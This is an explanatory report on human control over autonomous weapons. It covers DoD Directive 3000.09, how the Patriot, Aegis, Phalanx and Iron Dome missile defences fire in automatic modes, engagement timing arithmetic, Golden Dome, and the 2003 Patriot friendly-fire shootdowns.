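# Autonomous missile defence, human control over lethal force, and targeting from mass surveillance data

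## What it means to have a human in the loop

Since 1980 the US Navy has used a rapid-firing gun called the Phalanx on its ships to shoot down missiles and aircraft at close range. An operator normally controls it directly. When more threats come in than a person can follow, the operator can switch the gun to an automatic mode, in which it fires at whatever meets its preset criteria unless someone stops it. In a drone strike on land, by contrast, analysts might pick out a man because his phone records (which numbers the phone called, when, and from where) resemble those of known militants. A crew then watches him on a screen, an officer gives the order, and a person releases the missile.

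The drone strike has a human in the loop because a person must approve each attack before the weapon fires. The gun in automatic mode has a human on the loop because it can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If nobody can stop the weapon in time, the human is out of the loop. These labels describe who approves the shot but not how the target was chosen, which is what matters most for the man with the phone. We therefore can't tell from the label alone which arrangement is more likely to kill the wrong person. The officer approves a particular killing based on an inference about who someone is, while the gun fires at fast objects closing on a ship without its operator approving each shot.

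### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the steps in attacking a target the kill chain. They divide it up in several ways, but five steps are enough here. First, a sensor or a person detects something. Second, a person or a program identifies it as a missile, an airliner, a tank or a particular man. The third step is the decision to attack, and the fourth is firing. The fifth is assessing what the shot did, to determine whether to fire again.

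| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sensors, a person, or both | Sensors | Sensors |
| Identify | Software or a person | Software, while a person watches | Software |
| Decide | A person approves this attack | Software applies preset criteria; a person can veto | Software applies preset criteria |
| Fire | A person, or the weapon once a person has approved | The weapon, unless a person stops it | The weapon |
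| Assess | Usually a person | Software or a person | Software, or a person afterwards |

Only one row in the first column has to involve a person. A sniper who finds, recognises and shoots his own target is in the loop, and so is an operator who presses a button to approve a target that software has found, classified and ranked. The operator may know almost nothing about the target beyond what the screen shows.

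Whether a human supervisor is on the loop depends on how much time they have to understand the situation and intervene. A supervisor who has two seconds to press a stop button is nominally on the loop, but is out of it in practice if two seconds is too short to understand what is happening.

A single machine can move between the columns. The Phalanx does so when someone turns a switch. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can run a whole mission by itself while an operator supervises, according to its maker. In practice, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an operator reportedly still makes the final decision on each target. A rule and a design choice keep a person in the loop there, and a military could change either.

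### Directive 3000.09

The best-known official attempt to sort weapons along these lines is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. The department, also called the Department of War since September 2025, issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with a longer text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the department 90 days to update it again, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

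The 2023 text defines these systems by what the operator does, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. An autonomous weapon system, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon designed to let people step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur." A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, places the human in the loop for semi-autonomous weapons, on the loop for supervised ones, and out of the loop for fully autonomous ones.

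The match is less exact than it looks, because a semi-autonomous weapon can still be highly automated. Under the directive's glossary, it may acquire, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones selected, time the shot and steer itself to impact. The operator must keep control only over the decision to select the target, which is the "decide" row of the table.

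A "specific target group" means a discrete set of things, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. The definition does not resolve every case. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether an operator has still selected those targets, and therefore which category the swarm belongs to.

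The central requirement for every weapon in either category is that its design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not define "appropriate", and American officials have defended the omission. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls the word "a flexible term" because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon, the setting and the kind of war. By the same account, the judgment covers broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and people need not steer it or approve each shot. Because the standard is flexible, outsiders have no test for whether a given weapon meets it and must rely on the officials who do the judging.

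Those officials come in through the senior review. Before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, two under secretaries (for policy, and for research and engineering) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before the military fields it, there is a second approval, in which the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research. In the first round the reviewers must verify, among other things, that:

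- the design lets people exercise appropriate judgment
- the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise break off or ask for more input
- the design and the plan for using it account for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review

Some weapons, including the Phalanx, are exempt from this review. The directive exempts supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and other craft with people in them against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that leave very little time to respond or involve more threats at once than a crew can handle. It also exempts those defending uncrewed craft that the military has deployed. The exemption does not cover every defensive weapon. An operator must supervise, the defence must be local, and the weapon may select only "materiel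 targets", which means equipment. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) stated the same limit more directly, by excluding "selecting humans as targets". Both wordings restrict what the weapon selects, but people can still die when it selects equipment such as an aircraft, which usually has a crew.

Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from the senior review, as are autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review, and the rule on human judgment still applies to them.

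The directive does not forbid a weapon that picks out and attacks people on its own, but such a weapon would fall outside all of these exemptions and so would need both approvals.

Nobody outside the Pentagon can say how strict the review is in practice. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it, according to a congressional report cited by Kahn (2023) in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*. Kahn found no evidence that this had changed. Later in 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", though a law for fiscal year 2026 now requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when that happens.

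The directive has another gap, which matters more for the man with the phone. It regulates weapons such as the ship's gun closely, but it does not apply to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems." A program that scores people from phone records and passes names to an analyst is a decision-support system, meaning software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the order to attack to a person. On a plain reading, the directive does not cover such a program, and the drone that later carries out the strike is at most semi-autonomous, so it does not need the senior review either. CSIS similarly argues that treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system would require a new definition.

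### "Always in the loop"

Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the drafters deliberately left out the phrase. Michael Horowitz is a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive. He wants the military to adopt autonomous weapons faster, so he has a reason to stress how permissive the directive is, but the text supports his reading.

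In 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted an unnamed Defense Department official as saying that, according to Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous capabilities. This misdescribes the directive, which has a category for weapons that select and engage targets without further input from an operator. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the Phalanx, which has been able to do this for more than forty years. A 2024 essay in the magazine Providence describes defence officials offering the same reassurance at more panels than its writer could count. It identifies only one such commitment in Pentagon policy, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promises a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

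The 2012 directive has also been misread as stricter than it was. Kahn recalls that the advocacy group Human Rights Watch described it as a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, while some Pentagon leaders took it for a bureaucratic barrier to building them. It was neither. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls the new text an inadequate response to the dangers. The review also notes that the drafters dropped the word "human" before "operator", but this makes little difference because the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

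Horowitz's explanation for why people still say "human in the loop" is that senior people sometimes misstate policy, and sometimes mean a different loop. Some commander always authorises the use of force and sends the weapon out. If that counts as being in the loop, the official who spoke to NOTUS was telling the truth. But the phrase then applies to every weapon ever used on orders, and it cannot reassure a listener who took it to mean that a person approves each attack.

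### Where the loop begins and ends

Whether the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile in service since 1991, has a human in the loop depends on which steps the loop includes. As Providence describes it, a fighter pilot's radar picks up an aircraft, and the pilot establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set region of the sky, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft again and works out the best path to it. A human is in the loop if it includes the pilot's decision to attack that aircraft, but not if it covers only the missile's final search and approach.

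The directive takes the wider view, classing "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous so long as crews use them in ways that "maximize the probability" that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets the operator selected. That outcome depends on the pilot choosing carefully where and when to shoot, and on the sky not changing much while the missile is in flight, because nothing in the missile guarantees it.

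Horowitz then imagines a newer missile, fired where jamming has cut off communications. A commander has authorised force and an operator launches the missile. It turns on its seeker, searches for a target with image-recognition software and destroys what it finds, and nobody can call it back. In Horowitz's view, an accountable human has made the decision, just as with the AMRAAM, and the only difference is that the seeker is more advanced.

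That understates the importance of what the pilot knew. The AMRAAM pilot had already found one aircraft and judged it hostile, so the missile only had to find it again. If the operator of the newer missile has likewise picked out a particular flight of bombers, little has changed. If he fires into a stretch of sky so that the missile can attack any aircraft of an enemy type, the software identifies the target and, in the directive's sense, also selects it. The missile is then an autonomous weapon, although the two launches could look the same from the cockpit. When assessing any claim about a human in the loop, it is therefore useful to ask what the last person to decide knew about the particular thing or person the weapon hit.

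Horowitz would replace "in the loop" with language about human judgment and responsibility. The American government has also resisted "meaningful human control", the standard some campaigners and states want in a treaty. That standard would require people to understand, limit and be able to stop a weapon's use of force. Horowitz is right that "in the loop" misleads when nobody defines it. But if it means that a person approves each attack before the weapon fires, it separates weapons that need this approval from those that don't. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" blurs that distinction.

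### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law of war applies to the attack whatever the arrangement, and the directive requires those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to comply with that law. Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions contains the standard wording of the three duties that matter most for choosing targets. The United States never ratified that treaty, but it accepts the core of all three duties as binding on everyone.

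Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Many governments hold that members of an armed group with a continuing combat role can be attacked at other times too, but how to tell who has such a role has long been disputed. If there is doubt, the Protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian, and the Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law-of-war manual in 2023. For the ship's gun, distinction depends on whether the incoming object is an attacking missile or aircraft, and speed, course and height are imperfect evidence of that. Phone records can help establish whom a man talks to and where he goes, but a militant's brother, doctor or driver may have records much like the militant's own.

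Once a target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack that the attacker expects to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated." The test depends on what the commander knew or should have known at the time, so civilian deaths do not by themselves prove a breach. There is no formula for it, because nobody has a common unit for a neighbour's life and the value of removing one militant. The problem seldom arises when a gun fires over open sea, but it arises every time a missile is fired at a house. A mistake about distinction also invalidates the assessment, because killing a man who is not a militant brings no military advantage to weigh against anyone's death.

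Precautions in attack are the practical steps that accompany the other two duties. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practicable at the time, so a crew with seconds to save its ship is required to do less than one that has followed a man for days. The attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive, so somebody must be able to notice this and stop the weapon. The attacker must finish these checks before launching a missile that no one can recall.

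## How missile defences fire without an operator's order

A missile-defence crew has to do most of its checking before a target appears. The crew or the system's engineers describe in advance how an attacking missile behaves on radar. A computer then compares each object the radar detects with that description, and in automatic mode a match is enough for the system to fire. Phalanx can work this way, as can Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, and Aegis, which runs the radars and weapons on American cruisers and destroyers. All three can attack "without a human pulling the trigger on each shot", according to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an ARI policy paper on military AI.

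Armed forces automated these defences because people could no longer keep up with the attackers. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, traces the American effort to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945. By the late 1950s, a computer network called SAGE combined reports from many radars and showed operators which defences could reach each aircraft, but the operators still ordered the attack. In 1967, Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-supplied missiles that flew low over the water. After the sinking, the US Navy developed Phalanx, according to Bode and Watts's *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of 28 air defence systems. They report that at least 89 militaries now operate air defences.

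### From radar echo to launch

Suppose a cruise missile is flying low toward a warship. The ship's radar sends out pulses, and some bounce back. A single echo could come from a bird or a wave, but when several echoes in a row line up, the computer joins them into a track, a running record of where one object has been. It uses the track to calculate the object's speed, height and course. The Aegis radar can follow more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021).

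The next step is classification. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a paper by a US Navy commander, lists what Aegis takes into account:

- the object's range, bearing and height
- its course and speed, whether it is approaching, and how close it will pass
- whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water
- its reply to a coded radio signal that asks whether it is friendly

Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers the signal with a military code, and airliners answer with a civilian one. A missile does not answer, but neither does a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Some systems also check the track against approved engagement zones, which Bode and Watts describe as maps built from the flight paths of airliners and friendly aircraft. All of this evidence is indirect, and if the computer misidentifies the object, every later step relies on that error.

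If there are several threats, the computer ranks them by rules that people set earlier. Distance alone would be a poor rule. A missile 20 km away travelling at 900 metres per second arrives in about 22 seconds, while one 10 km away travelling at 300 metres per second takes about 33, so the farther missile is more urgent.

The computer then picks a response and calculates where an interceptor could meet the target. A ship may have long- and short-range missiles, a gun, jammers and decoys. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a US Navy training text, describes software called the Ship Self-Defense System that combines data from a ship's sensors and shows operators a recommendation to engage. In automatic mode, the same software fires the weapons, jams the missile's radar or launches decoys by itself. The two modes can be identical until just before the launch, when they differ in whether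 the computer waits for a person.

After launch, the interceptor flies toward the point where it is predicted to meet the target, and some types switch on their own seeker for the last stretch. The radar then shows whether the target's track has ended, but this can be hard to judge because debris from a broken-up missile keeps moving for a while. If the target has survived, the sequence starts again with less time left.

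### Patriot

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, which keeps a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, which puts the human on the loop. The best published account of the difference is *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot, on and off, for more than 35 years. *Patriot Wars* describes semi-automatic mode as a modest step up from the Army's previous system and automatic mode as completely different. An engineer at one of the main contractors told Hawley that they had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard.

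Safeguard was an American defence against nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once a person authorised it to start, its computer would control most of the battle. That made sense for a system meant to stop warheads at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when there would be little else to hit and the country would accept almost any risk. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, in airspace shared with friendly aircraft and airliners, where the same kind of logic has many more chances to misclassify something. Hawley calls this logic "brittle" because it handles unusual or ambiguous cases badly.

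People set most of Patriot's behaviour long before a battle. Engineers wrote the engagement logic, and the crew chooses the mode. In automatic mode the crew has few ways to adjust what the computer does other than stopping it, which is why Hawley describes the mode as mostly "all-or-none". An operator can halt an engagement before launch or abort the interceptor in flight. Commanders can also put the launchers on standby, so that the system keeps tracking and classifying but cannot fire. But if the system is still in automatic mode when someone returns the launchers to ready, it will fire at any track that already qualifies. In 2003 an American pilot died because an officer in Iraq either did not know this or had forgotten it.

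When the Army fielded Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance was not to use automatic mode. Then Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley thinks engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to take part in each step, so crews turned automatic mode on. The Army was impressed and, in his view, trusted the mode far more than it should have.

### Aegis

Aegis crews write many of their own rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. Another training text, *Fire Control Systems*, explains that these statements "define automatic actions for targets meeting specific conditions." A statement might apply to fast, low objects that approach from a certain direction and send no reply identifying them as friendly.

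*Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) describes four settings for a ship's missile defences. In manual, people carry out the engagement. In Semi-Auto, the computer does part of the aiming and the operator decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more, but a person must still act before anything fires. Only Auto-Special fires without further permission at whatever meets its conditions, though the crew can still intervene. A ship can mix these settings, for example by using Auto-Special for cruise missiles and Auto SM for aircraft, since a cruise missile may give much less warning.

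The preparation starts months before a ship sails. A board of officers and senior sailors studies the region and its likely threats and recommends rules to the captain, who approves them. On arrival, the crew disables the weapons and tests the rules against real traffic to see whether anything in the area would trigger them. Whatever the computer's output, no voltage can reach the launchers unless someone has inserted a key and turned it to green. Only the captain, or an officer the captain has authorized in writing, may activate the rules.

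Scharre watched a crew demonstrate each setting on a simulator at the Navy's training centre in Virginia. In manual, the sailors went from a new track to a launch in well under a minute. In Semi-Auto, they took less than half as long. In Auto-Special, a launch took what he calls "a handful of heartbeats." An officer still kept a hand on the key, turned it to green only once the target had appeared, and turned it back as soon as the missile had launched. In the last run, the crew let the computer fire a missile and then destroyed that missile in flight.

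Montgomery goes further and maintains that Navy doctrine keeps a human in the loop on Aegis, because the key puts a deliberate break before firing. Whether that is right depends on how the crew uses the key. An officer who turns it for one known track has approved one attack and is in the loop, but an officer who leaves it on green during a large raid has allowed the computer to attack whatever its rules select, and is on the loop. Pete Galluch, the captain who ran the demonstration, told Scharre that he had spent months at a time in the Gulf with no automatic rules active. But he kept a package of them ready to switch on with one button if his watch team of ten or twelve could no longer follow everything coming in.

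The operators Montgomery interviewed were cautious because they did not fully trust the automatic setting, partly because it is hard to predict how a large number of separate rules will interact, and partly because rough weather and coastlines can make a radar show objects that aren't there or miss real ones. Being able to interrupt an engagement doesn't solve this by itself. An essay published by The Cove, an Australian Army website, argues that Aegis crews know they may be too slow to intervene, and so put their effort into getting the rules right beforehand, an approach it calls "human-starts-the-loop".

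Work is more confident because both Patriot and Aegis can return quickly to human control, which he says matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. But someone must first notice a reason to make the switch.

### Phalanx and Iron Dome

Phalanx is a ship's last defence against missiles and aircraft that have got past its other defences. It is nearly self-contained, with its own radar and gun on one mount and control panels elsewhere on the ship. Once the crew has switched it to automatic, they can stop it by changing the mode back or ordering it to hold fire. They have little time to do so, because its range is only a kilometre or two. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers the last 1.5 km in five seconds, and one at 900 metres per second covers it in less than two.

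Official descriptions of Phalanx can obscure the fact that it can fire without an operator's order. In a statement that Bode and Watts reproduce, a British defence minister told Parliament in 2014 that Phalanx was among the few weapons that find their own targets, but that a person must still authorise the release of weapons. A British military publication that Bode and Watts cite describes an automatic mode in which the gun destroys incoming rockets in self-defence. Both descriptions can be true if "authorise" includes switching the gun to automatic before any target appears.

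Iron Dome, the Israeli defence against rockets and shells, also predicts where each one will land, which the other systems don't need to do in the same way. An unguided rocket follows a predictable arc once its motor has burned out. Ignoring air resistance, a rocket that the radar finds 2 km up, moving forward at 200 metres per second and climbing at 100, will land about 33 seconds later and 6.6 km farther on. An error of one per cent in the forward speed shifts that point by only 66 metres, which is usually accurate enough to tell a town from a field. The computer compares the predicted impact point with a map of areas that commanders want to protect. If the rocket is heading for open ground, the battery can save its interceptor.

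People therefore set the map and the engagement rules beforehand, and an operator can override the computer in the seconds before launch. It is less clear how much the operator normally does. *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons* says Iron Dome has a completely autonomous defensive mode. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that operators of such systems, when they had any role, could only accept or override the computer's plan within seconds. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, has suggested that Phalanx and Iron Dome seem to stay under meaningful human control, because they work within tight limits, target munitions and allow an override. Bode and Watts disagree, because an override helps only if the operator understands both the situation and the computer's criteria, and they found that operators often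 don't understand one or the other.

### How many seconds there are

Simple arithmetic shows why designers wanted these modes. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a low missile until it is fairly close. With heights in metres, the distance in kilometres at which a radar can first see it is about:

4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height)

For an antenna 16 metres above the sea and a missile 4 metres above the sea, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (√16 + √4), or about 25 km.

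Now suppose an interceptor flying at 1 km per second has to hit the missile 5 km from the ship. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second takes about 66 seconds to get from the radar horizon to that point. The interceptor takes 5 seconds to get there, so the ship must launch it within 61 seconds of detecting the missile. If the missile travels at 900 metres per second, it gets there in 22 seconds, and the ship must launch within 17.

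| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile would reach the ship | 82 s after detection | 27 s after detection |
| Latest launch for a single shot | 61 s | 17 s |
| Latest first launch that leaves time to check the result for 5 s and shoot again | 48 s | 2 s before detection |
| Time per missile if four arrive together and one crew takes them in turn | 15 s | 4 s |

To leave time for a second try, the first interceptor has to meet the missile farther out, so it must launch earlier, as the third row shows. Against the slow missile, it must launch 13 seconds earlier. Against the fast one, the ship would have to fire before its radar could detect the missile. Even if the crew could judge the first result instantly, they would have only about 7 seconds to launch, and if judging it takes more than about 4 seconds, a second try is impossible. A ship in that position can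 instead fire two interceptors at once, which uses up its supply twice as fast.

All of these figures favour the defender because they are calculated as if the radar found the missile the moment it cleared the horizon, classification took no time and the interceptor started at full speed. If tracking and classification take 5 seconds, a crew has 12 seconds left against one fast missile, or 3 seconds for each of four.

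Judging by Scharre's demonstration, manual control is workable against one slow missile but would probably fail against a fast one, unless the crew were much quicker than the "under a minute" he recorded. Semi-Auto would be a close call against the fast missile. The sailors in the demonstration also knew that a target was about to appear. Montgomery opens with a fictional attack on an American destroyer in the South China Sea, which has its key turned off and its computer set to wait for permission. Chinese missiles flying at three times the speed of sound hit the ship just as its own interceptors begin to climb.

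Even when an operator must formally approve each shot, 4 seconds per missile realistically leaves time only to accept the computer's recommendation or object to it. Bode and Watts argue that at such speeds approval becomes a brief chance to veto. An operator who is formally in the loop therefore does the job of one who is on the loop.

The time available varies greatly with the threat, and an aircraft or another ship that can detect it beyond the horizon may add minutes of warning. A ballistic missile comes from high above, so the horizon hides much less of its flight, but it arrives several times faster than most cruise missiles. A propeller-driven attack drone at 50 metres per second, flying as low as the missile in the example, would leave about six and a half minutes for the first shot. A single drone is no reason to take the decision away from a person, but forty arriving together would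 leave under ten seconds for each.

### Recent use, and what it proves

In 2026 Iran attacked with a mix of drones and advanced ballistic missiles while American forces were running short of interceptors, as Turse reported in *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (2026). A raid like that forces a crew to deal with many slow objects and a few very fast ones at the same time, which is what automatic modes are for.

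American forces had used about 1,500 Patriot interceptors, some 65 per cent of the stock, by late August, according to AP's *Iran war has burned through 65% of US Patriot missiles, analysis says* (2026). That month, Ukraine was urgently asking for more Patriot missiles to stop nightly Russian ballistic missile attacks, according to Reuters' *What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026).

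Crews fired many interceptors, but these numbers do not show which mode the crews used. If Hawley is right that ballistic missiles come too fast for a person to take part in each step, many of the Patriot launches against them were probably automatic. However, he also reported in 2017 that the US Air Force kept the authority to approve any Patriot shot. A commander at a distant headquarters might have authorised fire against a whole raid while the battery's computer chose the individual targets and launched the interceptors. Crews had more time against drones, and could have kept Patriot in semi-automatic mode or left the drones to other weapons.

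American warships shot down Houthi missiles and drones in and around the Red Sea from late 2023 into 2025. In January 2024 the destroyer Gravely used its Phalanx against a cruise missile that had come within about a mile, according to American officials quoted in the press. A crew would have had almost no time to aim and fire by hand at that distance, so the Phalanx was most likely in automatic mode. This is an inference from the distance, since a description of the shot doesn't show which mode the system was in.

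Interceptor shortages also put pressure on the preset rules. In *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause*, Crissy (2026) reports Pentagon warnings about dwindling stocks of Patriot and THAAD, another American defence against ballistic missiles, and discusses with a former Israeli general how interception policy may change. A defender with few missiles left might fire one interceptor per target instead of two, or let more rockets fall on open ground. Nobody can work that out in 17 seconds, so commanders have to decide beforehand which places to protect less. In automatic mode, the computer then applies their decision shot by shot.

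### Golden Dome

The most ambitious plan to extend missile defence is Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025 under the name "Iron Dome for America". It is meant to protect the whole United States from ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. The order called for satellites to detect and track missiles throughout their flight, interceptors in orbit to hit them soon after launch, and defences closer to the ground to stop those that get through. Much of the plan joins existing kinds of radar and interceptor into one network, and the main new element is the interceptors in orbit.

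Boost-phase interceptors would have to hit a missile while its engines are still burning, which for a solid-fuelled intercontinental missile is about three minutes. Suppose that satellites take 45 seconds to detect the launch and establish a track, and that an interceptor starts 480 km away and averages 4 km per second. The interceptor needs 120 seconds to reach the missile, which leaves 15 of the 180 seconds for someone to decide whether to fire.

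Taking time to decide whether to fire makes a defence in orbit more expensive, which isn't the case on a ship. Each second of waiting shortens every interceptor's reach by 4 km, and because satellites keep moving around the Earth, the country must then put more interceptors in orbit to leave no gaps. Planners could save a great deal of money by having the computer fire at once. The January 2025 order did not specify whether a person must approve each shot.

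Such interceptors may also not qualify for Directive 3000.09's exemption from senior review. The exemption covers only local defence, and striking a missile above the country that launched it is hard to describe as local. A false alarm would also be more serious there, because the rocket might be carrying a satellite and the government that launched it could mistake the interception for the start of an attack.

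## How automated air defences have killed the wrong people

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Between those dates, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked onto it. According to a review by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of Pentagon advisers, Patriot's assigned job in the war was to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. In both shootdowns, the system reported a missile of one of these two types, but its interceptor hit a friendly jet.

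### The Tornado

An RAF Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at about 2.48 am local time after a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their display for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent the friend-or-foe signal and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry. They fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

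According to Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the battery was in semi-automatic mode, and a human operator accepted the computer's identification and approved the shot. The RAF board described the battery as operating "autonomously", by which it meant that the crew were working without a direct link to their headquarters.

The computer misclassified a Tornado jet as a missile because engineers had based its criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. This made the criteria so broad that a jet descending toward the battery met them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. It also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But a crew who believe a missile is about to hit them have a strong reason not to wait, and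 the Army had trained this crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The friend-or-foe check failed because the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used, though these would not have helped if the transponder had no power. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the battery crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

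The board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the aircraft's route. US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the transponder and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the Pentagon news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The board's longer list is more useful for preventing another accident, because transponders will sometimes fail and a defence that treats a missing signal as a sign of an enemy needs another way to recognise friendly aircraft.

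Early press reports had suggested that the airmen were at fault. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) repeated a report that the Tornado had missed the zone cleared for friendly aircraft. The board found that the Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights, and that its route might have been different if the people who wrote the procedures had considered where the Patriots were.

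### The F-16

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked onto an F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon the other crew thought they had seen, and damaged the radar without hurting anyone, according to Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*.

Government Executive, reporting on an Army briefing, wrote that the Patriot battery's crew had taken cover and left the system to run automatically, and that its radar had misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. If that is right, no human was in a position to correct the mistake. It remains unclear why the Patriot did not fire first, or how long the pilot had to react. According to the Defense Science Board's summary, the pilot also mistook the Patriot for an enemy missile site and attacked it. An article in the newsletter Trench Art, *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*,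 reports that the Air Force maintained the pilot did not know the radar was American. The article also quotes another F-16 pilot, who complained that Patriot crews were "locking us up on a regular basis."

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby.

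On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk when Patriot batteries reported an incoming ballistic missile. According to Hawley, there was no missile, and the track came from electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the end of its flight, and Hawley thinks it found White's jet where the ballistic missile should have been. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* reports that Army investigators could not establish for certain why it hit the jet.

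Central Command, however, concluded that operators at two batteries and the command centre had all mistaken White's jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a Washington Post report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile" and ordered a battery to "launch status", according to findings quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, which gives no exact time for the decision.

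In Central Command's version, people meant to fire but were wrong about the target, as with the Tornado, whereas in Hawley's, an officer triggered a launch by accident. Central Command's findings did not explain the misidentification. Hawley's version better explains how the system could report a ballistic missile, since a jet returning to a carrier flies very differently from one.

The staff did violate standard procedures, according to the findings. A later Army board faulted the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do and probably did not know they had engaged an aircraft. The extra precaution also created a new way to make a mistake, because the officer had to remember which mode his batteries were in.

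### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 30 days of the war, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The Defense Science Board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly aircraft to each enemy missile. At that ratio, a system that identifies almost every aircraft correctly can still raise many false alarms, because there are thousands of friendly aircraft to misidentify for each enemy missile.

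The table shows how this works if the system correctly detects all nine missiles and misclassifies a small share of the friendly flights.

| Share of friendly flights misclassified | False alarms in 41,000 flights | Share of all missile alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 31% |
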